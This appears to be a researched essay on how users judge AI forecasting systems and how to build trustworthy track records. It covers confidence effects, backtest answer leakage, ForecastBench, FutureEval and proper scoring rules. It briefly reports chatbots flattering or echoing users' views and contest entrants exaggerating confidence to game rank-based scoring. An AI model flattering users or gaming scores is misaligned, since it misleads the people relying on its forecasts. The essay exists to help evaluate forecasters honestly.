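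She may also find errors harder to spot. A false answer about physics can contain a contradiction that a careful reader notices, but a forecast can be well argued and still be wrong. Jones and colleagues found that true answers had an advantage over false ones only when the participant was already confident, and people rarely have good reason to be confident about the future. However, in an earlier experiment they describe, by Yaniv and Kleinberger, people who guessed the dates of historical events learned which adviser was better without being given the answers. An estimate of 1450 for the signing of the US constitution is obviously wrong even to someone who doesn't know the exact date. A sales forecast ten times the usual figure might be obviously wrong too, but a user would not notice that a 30% forecast should have been 15%.

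When outcomes do arrive, they are less informative than the answers in these experiments. If an AI's favoured outcome happens 80% of the time, about 59% of new users would see at least one miss in their first four questions. Those users might abandon the AI too soon, like the participants who bet against a better model.

The finding about feedback probably applies to forecasts that users can check quickly, such as tomorrow's rain or next week's sales. For slower questions, a record of past forecasts can spare users the wait, as it did for Önkal and colleagues' students. Most of Jones and colleagues' participants were undergraduates with no money at stake, so people with more to lose might look harder for such a record.

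People were less persuaded overall when they saw only a line stating the AI's answer instead of having a conversation with it, but they still needed feedback to distinguish a good source from a bad one. This format, used in part of the third experiment, is closer to a bare probability than a conversation is. With feedback, 25% of people followed the answer after a perfect record and 6% after a run of errors. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

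### Paying for a lucky streak

Feedback can also mislead, because a forecaster with no skill is sometimes right several times in a row. In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014) tested the extreme case by having 378 students in Thailand and Singapore bet on five tosses of a fair coin. To rule out tricks, participants supplied the coins and a different volunteer made each toss. Each participant had five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one toss, and could pay 10 tokens to open an envelope before betting or open it for free afterwards.

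The researchers had divided the predictions so that about half the participants would get a correct prediction for the first toss, about a quarter for both of the first two, and so on. By the last toss, 23 people had received four correct predictions in a row by luck. Excluding the 55 people who bought the first prediction, about 9% of participants paid for the next one after one correct prediction, and 43% did after four. Only 1% to 4% paid after a mix of correct and incorrect predictions. In each round, between 72% and 89% of buyers bet on the predicted outcome. Students who did well on a probability test responded as strongly to a streak as those who did badly.

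The 43% comes from at most 23 people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to 60%. The buyers may not all have been irrational, because participants knew the coins were fair but did not know where the predictions came from. Suppose a participant gave a 5% chance to some trick that made the predictions always right. Luck produces four correct predictions one time in 16, so after seeing four she should raise that 5% to about 46%. Only someone certain there was no trick should have ignored the streak entirely.

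In a later experiment, reported in *When Transparency Fails*, Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) repeated the design with 750 students in Singapore and showed some of them a diagram of how the predictions had been divided. After four correct predictions, 36% of those who had not seen the diagram paid for the fifth, compared with 16% of those who had. Each figure comes from only about a dozen people, but the gap was similar after three correct predictions (27% and 12%). The diagram worked less well when the fee went to charity. After four correct predictions, 45% of those who had seen it still paid, perhaps because they felt that a good deed would keep their luck going, or because they liked giving.

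Users of AI forecasters rarely see the records of all the systems that made guesses, including those that were wrong. If 160 systems with no skill each answered four even-odds questions, about ten would get all four right, and those ten would be the easiest to advertise. People can also give too much weight to a genuine success. When Nate Silver's model correctly predicted the winner in all 50 states in the 2012 presidential election, commentators hailed it as a triumph for statistical prediction, according to Dietvorst and colleagues. But the 50 state results were not independent of one another.

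Allan Lichtman, a professor known for calling nine of the previous ten presidential elections correctly, wrongly forecast that Kamala Harris would win in 2024. If a hundred people called ten elections by tossing a coin, about one would match his earlier record. Lichtman may well forecast better than chance, but a voter who followed him because of those nine successes could not have known how much of his record was luck.

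## Confidence, explanations and agreement as substitutes for accuracy

A user who won't learn the outcome for months can still judge a forecast by how confident it is, the reasons given for it and whether it agrees with her own view. All three have some connection with accuracy, but any of them can lead her to rely on the less accurate forecaster.

### Confidence

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One was fairly well calibrated and the other was overconfident. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, both advisers favoured the same direction for every stock and were right on 18 of 24, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points, giving 80% where the other gave 65%.

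Price and Stone tested an earlier suggestion by Yates and colleagues that people prefer forecasters who make extreme judgements. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. His confidence made them think he knew more and, in the third experiment, affected how often they thought he had been right. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is correct more often.

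Following this preference can cost a user accuracy. Suppose an AI forecaster gives 95% to the outcome it favours on every question and is right 75% of the time. Its Brier score is

0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.95² = 0.2275

A rival that favours the same outcomes but gives them 75% scores

0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so overconfidence has removed most of the first system's advantage over a coin toss. In general, if a forecaster gives probability *q* to events that happen with frequency *p*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The second term is the penalty for poor calibration, which is 0.04 for the system that gives 95% and 0.0225 for an adviser who adds 15 points to calibrated forecasts.

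Users can easily overlook this penalty because it applies only when the systems are wrong. On the three questions in four that both systems get right, the 95% forecast is closer to the outcome, so a user who asks after each question which system did better will usually name the overconfident one. Even if she calculates Brier scores, the overconfident system has a 24% chance of being ahead after ten questions.

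#### When people can check the adviser

Önkal and colleagues cite an experiment by Van Swol and Sniezek that compared five influences on whether people accept advice, including the adviser's accuracy. The adviser's confidence had the largest effect. Sah and colleagues tested whether confidence still influences people when they learn how accurate the adviser is.

Participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by spreading probability over ten-pound ranges. An adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture then named one range and gave a confidence level, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for unconfident ones. Accurate advisers were right about all five people, while inaccurate ones missed every time by two to four ranges. In the second study, some of the 377 participants learned after each photograph how close the adviser had been, some never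 did, and some could find out by giving up one lottery ticket per photograph.

| Feedback on the adviser | Weight given to confident advisers | Weight given to unconfident advisers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For a fee | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance. With free feedback, accuracy mattered instead, and people gave accurate advisers a weight of 0.82 and inaccurate ones 0.53. Without feedback, the weights were 0.77 and 0.79.

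Free feedback also led people to rate inaccurate advisers as less credible if they had been confident. On a five-point scale, people rated the confident ones 2.39 and the others 2.98. Accurate advisers got about the same rating either way. But confidence did not significantly reduce the weight people gave to inaccurate advice, so a forecaster may lose credibility for a confident mistake without losing as much influence.

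Following the confident adviser was reasonable when there was no feedback. Someone who puts 95% on a single range is claiming to know much more than someone who puts 30% on it, and Sah and colleagues note that confidence and accuracy often went together in earlier studies that let advisers choose their own confidence. It is more worrying that people checked confident advisers less while giving their advice more weight, since that is where an undetected error would do the most damage. When people could get feedback only by giving up a ticket, 53% of those with an unconfident adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Many people had good reason not to, because a photograph could earn at most two tickets.

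#### A confident adviser with an uncertain forecast

Despite these results, the maker of an AI forecaster may not need to push its probabilities towards 0% and 100% to win customers. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies, with 4,806 participants, that separated an adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not mind advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one event more likely than another. When participants had to choose between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain.

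According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident added "probably". In later work, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that putting a confidence interval around a numerical estimate generally made people more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own, although the increase was not statistically significant in every study.

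An AI forecaster can therefore give a probability of 70% without putting users off. This is compatible with the earlier finding about overconfident advisers. The students in Price and Stone's study compared two sets of probabilities, neither of which expressed certainty, so people may welcome probabilities in general and still prefer a forecaster who gives 90% to one who gives 75%.

Not everyone shares that preference. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed highly predictable. Advisers could also appear more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if this lowered their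 average confidence.

Variation in a forecaster's probabilities is a better cue to accuracy than high confidence, since a forecaster who can tell likely events from unlikely ones has to give them different probabilities. But variation is just as easy to fake. A system that assigned 20% and 80% at random would vary its forecasts widely and, on even-odds questions, would average a Brier score of 0.34.

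### Explanations

A language model can also explain its forecast, often at length. Few customers would read all 212 sources behind FutureSearch's 7% forecast, but a long explanation may still reassure them.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. They recorded the probability each model internally assigned to its answer, which users do not normally see. Then 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

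People generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. As a result, the models got only 50% to 63% right, and someone used to a chatbot that does better would expect higher accuracy.

That cannot explain why people were so poor at telling good answers from bad ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, while the users' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. On the exam questions, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do significantly better.

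In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, short ones 24 to 34, and the briefest about nine, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at recognising which answers were right. By the same measure, people scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word versions.

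The researchers suggest that training may be partly responsible, because developers adjust models towards responses that people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model may also generate an answer first and then whatever text best supports it.

People had least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure" and most in those that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people overestimated the model less and were better at spotting its errors. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because they seldom knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Someone using an AI forecast is better off if she has a reasonable forecast of her own to fall back on.

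An AI forecaster's probability shows how sure it is of the outcome, but the user still has to decide whether to believe that probability. A long explanation might make her believe it more than she should. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI decisions, summarises earlier studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

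#### Forecasting with a good or a bad assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested how people forecast with a deliberately unreliable language model. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of December, including a US share index, the number of refugees arriving in Europe by sea that month and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. They could consult a chatbot throughout.

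One group used GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to follow the practices of superforecasters. A second group used the same model, told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. A control group used an older, weaker model that was not allowed to make forecasts. When the researchers asked the two GPT-4 assistants for their own forecasts, the superforecasting assistant missed by 4% to 55% and the overconfident one by 13% to 471%. The table gives the average error of the people who used each assistant, in standard deviations of the control group's errors.

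| Assistant | Error on all six questions | Error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Well-prompted | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Deliberately overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, the two GPT-4 groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, although one had a much worse adviser. The researchers think the Bitcoin question distorted this comparison, because many people seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. Without that question, the well-prompted assistant's users had 41% less error than the control group, and the overconfident assistant's users had 29% less. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers excluded the question after seeing the data. Oddly, the overconfident assistant's users also did better on the share index and the number of flights in operation, although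 their assistant's forecasts of both were worse.

The models in this experiment are several generations old, but how people used them is still of interest. Even a poor assistant may help people who have no idea of the right order of magnitude, or may make them think longer about the question. Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, however, so it can't show whether the bad assistant was better than no AI. The researchers also removed the largest and smallest 5% of errors on each question, which may have hidden some of the worst results of following bad advice. People made only one forecast per question, with the assistant already open, so it is impossible to calculate how far the advice moved their forecasts.

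Jones and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which conversations with a language model changed people's beliefs about forecasting questions. In Jones and colleagues' own experiments, people without feedback followed good and bad advisers about equally, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

### Agreement

A user who doesn't know the outcome can also check whether the AI agrees with her. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, show why this can work. Suppose she is right on a fraction *a* of yes-or-no questions, the adviser is right on a fraction *b*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

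ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If *a* is above one-half, a more accurate adviser will agree with her more often. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy unless she is usually right herself. The table compares two advisers, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. The last column gives roughly how many questions each must answer before the expected gap between them is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

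| What the user goes by | Better adviser | Worse adviser | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 80% right | 60% right | 40 |
| Agreement, when she is right 95% of the time | 77% agreement | 59% agreement | 50 |
| Agreement, when she is right 70% of the time | 62% agreement | 54% agreement | 300 |
| Agreement, when she is right 55% of the time | 53% agreement | 51% agreement | 5,000 |

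It therefore makes sense for her to pay most attention to agreement on questions where she is sure, if she is usually right when she is sure. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people do this, and call it the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. In their first experiment, 46 volunteers judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, then heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, whose errors were independent of the volunteers'. Even people who never learned the right answers came to value advisers who were more accurate and advisers whose confidence matched their accuracy.

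Users may lack the well-founded confidence that this method needs. When Jones and colleagues piloted their science and logic questions on 90 people, average confidence was 64% but only 47% of the answers were right. A user whose forecasts are no better than that can learn almost nothing about an adviser from whether the two agree.

#### The adviser who echoes the user

Independence matters even more, because judging an AI by agreement can favor one that repeats the user's view over one that is more accurate. Suppose a user is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. An AI that repeats her view agrees with her every time and is also right 70% of the time. An independent AI that is right 90% of the time agrees with her on only 66% of questions. The first AI can never correct her. In Bates and Granger's terms, its errors overlap completely with hers, so combining the two forecasts gains nothing.

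An AI and its user can make the same errors without any flattery, for example because both rely on the same news reports or overlook the same evidence. A user can also cause this by telling a chatbot her view before asking for a forecast, since the chatbot may simply affirm it, as ChatGPT mostly did in the charity experiment. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that people who judge advisers by agreement will overrate those who share their mistakes. They found distortions of this kind among participants who got no feedback and whose advisers' errors were correlated with their own.

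Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found the same habit in people using AI. Their participants read facts about two people at a speed-dating event and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. In each of the first 20 cases, an earlier group had been confident and at least 80% of its members had agreed. Depending on the condition, the model matched that majority view in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases. Participants did not learn how accurate the model was.

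People's reliance on the model in the next ten cases depended significantly on how often it had agreed with them. Yet the first 20 cases included some on which most people were confidently wrong, so the model that always agreed with the majority was wrong on all of those. Lu and Yin warn that users may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could compensate for those biases.

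People penalised some disagreements more than others. In another experiment, a model that contradicted people on cases they felt sure about lost influence if it had also agreed with them mostly on such cases. If it had agreed with them mostly on cases where they were unsure, such contradictions did not affect its influence. People therefore seem to weigh agreements and disagreements together rather than just count matches.

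In a version of the first experiment, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. Participants' reliance then depended mostly on that figure and no longer on agreement. Twenty cases are just about enough to distinguish a model that is right 80% of the time from one that is right half the time, so participants had good reason to switch to the accuracy figure.

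## Collecting forecasts for a public track record

Lu and Yin could tell their participants how often the model had been right because they already knew the answers. Users of an AI forecaster can learn this only if somebody has collected its forecasts and waited for the outcomes. Because that can take months or years, developers often run a backtest instead, in which they give the system questions that have already resolved and try to limit it to information from before the outcome. A backtest produces a score immediately, but the system may have had access to the answers.

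### The FiveThirtyNine claim

In 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, presented a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine in the paper *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. The name alluded to FiveThirtyEight, the website that Nate Silver founded. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bot's Brier score on 177 resolved Metaculus questions was 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the site's human forecasters as a group.

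The bot's lead depended on Platt scaling, a statistical adjustment for probabilities that are consistently too cautious or too extreme. Without it, the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, whose forecasts the researchers had not adjusted in the same way. Danny Halawi, who had helped build an earlier AI forecaster, found that the result did not hold up on a different set of questions. Critics also suspected that the bot had access to answers through misdated search results and because of confusion about when its training data ended.

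The lead was too small to support the claim even without leaks. If the gap between the two forecasters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, as in the earlier example of a user and an AI, it would take about 28,000 questions for a lead of 0.0018 to be twice its standard error. Roughly matching the crowd would still have been impressive in 2024, but the researchers called the bot superhuman before it had a live record that anyone could check.

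### How answers leak into backtests

Some leaks come from the questions themselves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system given the 2025 test date can infer that the answer is no, because the question could not yet have resolved yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and 10% in another allowed this kind of inference. If a system with a true Brier score of 0.10 could answer 4% of questions with certainty, its score would improve to 0.096, a gain more than twice the size of FiveThirtyNine's lead.

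Writing questions afterwards from news reports creates another problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such test set included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found shortcuts in this set's questions that let even weak classifiers get more than 80% of the yes-or-no answers right. Companies that fail also drop out of the news, so these test sets rarely include questions about the revenue of firms that turned out to have none.

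A forecasting system that searches the web can also find the outcome of a past event it is being tested on. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. In a backtest with a cutoff of 21 July 2024, its search tool returned a company's share price from July 2025 because the page had a live price display. Removing newer pages is not enough, because a modern search engine may rank old pages by what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although it became famous only during the pandemic.

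The model may also have learned the outcome in training. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but it is only a rough guide. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting that month between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They acknowledge that it could have guessed the date from earlier reports of a possible visit.

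Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their system's search results contained information from after the cutoff. The share of affected questions could be much higher, because the system searches repeatedly. If each question involved 20 results, each with an independent 1.65% chance of a leak, about 28% of questions would have at least one. To check how much leaks affected their results, the researchers substituted a 50% forecast on every question for which an automated judge had flagged at least five leaks. The Brier score worsened only from 0.1159 to 0.1166, so leaks probably contributed little to the system's accuracy. But the check was imperfect, because the judge had missed 9 of the 25 leaks that the researchers found by hand in a sample of 502 search records.

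Leaks invalidated another model's result. When Alur and colleagues ran their system on OpenAI's OSS-120b, it scored 0.1076 on a set of prediction-market questions, beating every other model and the market price. But 17% of its news searches had revealed something about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions, so the researchers dismissed the score as illusory. If they hadn't checked for leaks, the score could have earned the model a reputation for accurate forecasting.

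Paleka and colleagues admit that they cannot prove leaks inflated the published claims. Backtests also help developers choose between designs, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that several systems built with strict backtests later did well on live questions. But as of spring 2026, every outside claim that AI had matched the best human forecasters was still based on backtests, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026).

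### Steps for a live record

A system cannot look up the outcome of an event that has not happened, but a live record can still mislead if somebody can decide afterwards what counts. An organiser should therefore take these steps in order.

1. Fix the questions, and the source that will settle each one, before anyone forecasts. Otherwise the organiser can drop awkward questions or interpret vague ones to suit a favourite. Alexander's question about colds was hard to pin down. The superforecaster's answer depended on an ambiguity in the wording, and FutureSearch's AI pointed out that the US does not routinely count colds, Astral Codex Ten reports. A question in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* about the average US petrol price in April 2026 was much easier to settle, at $4.103, from official energy statistics. The organiser should also fix the scoring date and count only questions that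 could have resolved either way by then. If a question asks whether something will happen by December and it resolves in June, the answer is almost always yes.

2. Time-stamp every forecast and publish it before the outcome, so that nobody can alter it later. Teams in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub filed their forecasts in a public online repository, along with a description of their model. A company that sells its forecasts can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each one first and the forecast later, provided that it has to reveal them all.

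3. Require an answer to every question. Suppose a system averages 0.05 on 50 easy questions and 0.25 on 50 hard ones, where it does no better than answering 50%. Its overall Brier score is 0.15, but it could get 0.05 by skipping the hard ones. If the organiser treats each missing answer as a 50% forecast, skipping gains nothing.

4. Freeze the system or log every change to its model, prompts and tools, so that a maker cannot credit a new product with an old one's results. The log should include any market price the system saw, because it may simply have copied the price. It should also say how many runs went into each forecast. Averaging ten runs improved the Bridgewater system's Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140, so a customer who pays for one run may get a less accurate forecaster than the record suggests.

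5. Name a resolver who has no stake in the result. A maker that settles its own questions can decide doubtful cases in its favour. Independent resolvers make mistakes too, and Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for an automated method. If 3% of resolutions were wrong, a perfect forecaster would score 0.03 instead of 0. The resolver should therefore publish the evidence for each decision and say beforehand whether later revisions to official figures will count.

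6. Keep failed, withdrawn and anonymous entries visible. Suppose 40 questions all depend on who wins an evenly matched election. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and scores 0.25. A company could instead enter two anonymous bots, each certain of a different winner. One would score 0 and the other 1. If the company could withdraw the loser and put its name on the winner, it would seem to have a perfect forecaster.

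### ForecastBench and FutureEval

Two public systems follow most of these steps. One is ForecastBench, which updates its question bank every night (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Its software collects market questions from forecasting platforms and uses templates to generate dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

Anyone can enter a system based on a language model in ForecastBench. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that entrants receive 500 questions every two weeks and have 24 hours to answer them. ForecastBench publishes the forecasts a day later, begins resolving them after 14 days and ranks the system after 50 days. By then, enough questions have resolved for a fairly stable ranking, but it can only cover short-range forecasts. The original design also asked for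 forecasts up to ten years ahead, the longest of which will take a decade to score. A donor who used the ranking to judge a forecast about 2040 would be extrapolating from questions that resolved within weeks.

The original rules replaced each missing answer to a market question with the market price. Karger and colleagues conceded that some people might find this too generous. Most of the systems that Dominus tested did worse than the market price, so they would have improved their market scores by not answering. Dominus reports that a system must now answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and that any missing answers count as 50% forecasts.

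ForecastBench also accepts anonymous entries, but its leaderboard hides them until the reader clicks a button. In July 2026, one of the two AI entries that ranked above the superforecasters on market questions was anonymous, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Readers cannot tell whether several anonymous entries belong to the same company. ForecastBench could address this by publishing how many entries each anonymous team has made.

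Metaculus's FutureEval has three parts. For the model leaderboard, Metaculus gives all major models the same simple prompt on most of its open questions, so differences in score come mainly from the models. In the tournaments, developers enter their own bots. Professional forecasters provide a human baseline by answering some of the same questions, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. In the spring of 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions and compared the best bots with ten professionals on 99 of those questions.

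Bots can skip questions, but Metaculus ranks them by total points instead of average points. An entry called futuresearch had an average good enough for the top five that spring, but it came 41st because it had answered only 51 questions. This discourages entrants from answering only favourable questions, but it also lowers the rank of good systems that join late.

| | ForecastBench | FutureEval tournaments |
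|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 500 every two weeks | 300–500 a season |
| Source of questions | Forecasting platforms and templates | Metaculus staff and the main Metaculus site |
| Skipped questions | Count as a default forecast | Earn no points |
| Human comparison | Superforecasters surveyed in 2024 | Professionals answering in the same season |
| Access to code | Makers can keep it private | Metaculus staff can inspect it |

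ForecastBench collects evidence faster, while FutureEval has a more recent comparison with human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to survey superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

### Publishing AI forecasts beside experts'

Smaller organisations can also publish AI forecasts. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch beside those of experts and the Metaculus community. It includes the reasoning each AI system supplied and still shows questions after they are resolved or annulled, so readers can later check how accurate each company's forecasts were.

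The comparison is uneven because the forecasts date from different days. Mantic's are from 16 June, the experts could answer until 27 July, and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August, so the Metaculus forecasters had eight more weeks of news than Mantic. Bright Line Watch states these dates, so readers can allow for the difference. The experts forecast only six of the events, which is too few to rank the forecasters. A newspaper or university department could copy the format cheaply and make it fairer by collecting every forecast on the same day.

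### When an updated system is a new forecaster

Makers often change their systems, and a small change can make a large difference to accuracy. Cassi AI entered two versions of one system in ForecastBench, one of which reviewed any forecast that differed significantly from the market price. This step alone improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. xAI entered a preview of Grok 4.20 and expected the full release to do better, so the preview's score did not measure the full release's accuracy.

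Updates can also make a bot's forecasts worse. Metaculus revised a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring its forecasts closer to those of the site's community. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bot then averaged 2.76 points per live question, compared with 4.71 for the original prompt.

A system that changes each month will never have a long record if every change starts a new one, but continuing the record through every change lets a maker transfer a good reputation to a worse product. FutureEval's contests handle changes differently. On the model leaderboard, Metaculus names each bot after its model and search provider and counts only forecasts from the model's first year, because a model's knowledge becomes outdated. In the tournaments, developers can improve their bots during the season, so the final score reflects several months of a developer's work. The rules Metaculus set in 2024 barred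 developers from previewing a bot's answers to open questions and then adjusting the bot, since that would let a person influence the forecast.

An organiser can keep a record for each version of a forecasting system and, on a separate page, the combined results of all its maker's versions. The maker would assign a new version number whenever it changed the model, prompts, search tools or method of combining forecasts. Someone checking a forecast from last month needs the record of the version that made it, but a subscriber to a service that will keep changing should also look at how the maker's updates have turned out.

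The company's name alone does not identify a record. In the spring 2026 tournament, Preseen-Atlas came second and Preseen-Chestnut fifth. Midway through that summer's Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, Preseen-Chestnut was 40th.

Running the old and new versions side by side for a few rounds would show whether an update helped, because the two would make mostly the same errors. If the difference between their scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 per question, instead of the 0.15 assumed for two unrelated forecasters, an average difference of 0.01 would be twice its standard error after 100 questions instead of 900.

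### Trading profits as a record

Some makers point to trading profits instead of a score. According to Astral Codex Ten, one founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. In principle, profits are good evidence, because to profit a trader has to know something the price does not already reflect. Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading as a test of a finished system.

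Luck could also produce a profit, but the chance of a very large one is limited. At fair odds, a trader's expected wealth stays the same however she bets, so her chance of turning $35 into $2 million is at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. If a hundred companies each tried once, it would be very unlikely for any to succeed by luck, but if a million people tried, as many as 17 could be expected to. A founder who repeatedly emptied and refilled his account would also have had many chances.

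A 25% gain is much weaker evidence. At fair odds, a trader willing to lose everything has up to an 80% chance of being 25% ahead at some point. The founder said the portfolio was designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell, but his result is hard to judge without knowing what other risks the company took. Founders whose bots lost money have little reason to mention it, so successes are overrepresented in stories like these.

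Skill at trading may also differ from the skill a user needs. Alexander suggests that AI systems profit partly because they are fast and diligent enough to bet on hundreds of markets a week. The Kalshi founder said he could not repeat his result because his AI had already made the easy profits. That speed does not help a donor who wants a forecast about 2040.

Traders can also choose which questions to bet on. On 1,610 forecasts from a prediction market, the Bridgewater system had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the market price's 0.111. But Alur and colleagues reduced the score to 0.106 by combining the two, with about a third of the weight on the AI. A system like this might make money on questions where its forecasts contain information missing from the price, even if the price is more accurate on average.

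A company that wants to use profits as a track record should register all its accounts before trading and publish every deposit, withdrawal and trade, including those from accounts it closed at a loss. It should also record a probability for every market the system considered, so that others can score its forecasts on the markets where it didn't bet.

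## Scoring the record and stating what it shows

Two results from the summer of 2026 seem to conflict. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Wilson reports that in FutureEval, a team of professionals finished narrowly ahead of a team of the best bots. Whether the results conflict depends on how the organisers scored the forecasts and how much luck affected the scores.

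### Rules that make honesty pay

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can expect its best score by reporting the probability it believes. Suppose an AI forecaster puts the chance that a ceasefire will hold at 70%. Its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 if it reports 70% and 0.25 if it reports either 50% or 90%. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If an organiser scored the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same system could expect 0.42 for reporting 70% but 0.30 for reporting 100%, so it would score best by claiming a certainty it doesn't have.

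Metaculus uses another proper rule, which takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. It differs from the Brier score mainly on near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. If a system gives 99.9% instead of 99% to something that doesn't happen, its squared error grows by only 0.018, but its logarithmic loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9, so one such mistake can ruin its Metaculus score for a season.

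Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting is the best strategy only for a forecaster who wants the best average score. Contests often award prizes by rank. Suppose 20 entrants compete for one prize on ten unrelated questions, and all know that the likelier outcome of each question has an 80% chance. If everyone reports 80%, they tie, and each has a 5% chance of winning the prize in a random draw. If one entrant reports 95% on every question while the others report 80%, its expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.1825. But it wins outright if at most one of the ten likelier outcomes fails to occur, which has a 38% chance.

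An entrant who exaggerates in the same way wins about 10% of contests with 50 questions, still double an honest entrant's chance, but fewer than one in a thousand contests with 300. The winner of a short contest may therefore be overconfident as well as lucky. An organiser can remove the temptation to exaggerate by paying entrants in proportion to their scores.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

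Makers of AI forecasters could instead advertise calibration, which is easy to show on a chart. But a forecaster who gives her town's average chance of rain as her forecast every day would also be well calibrated.

Errors in different subjects can also cancel out. If a system's 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time for elections and 90% of the time for economic events, it looks calibrated over an equal mix of the two. A study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms found that crowd forecasts generally matched the frequency of events but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026).

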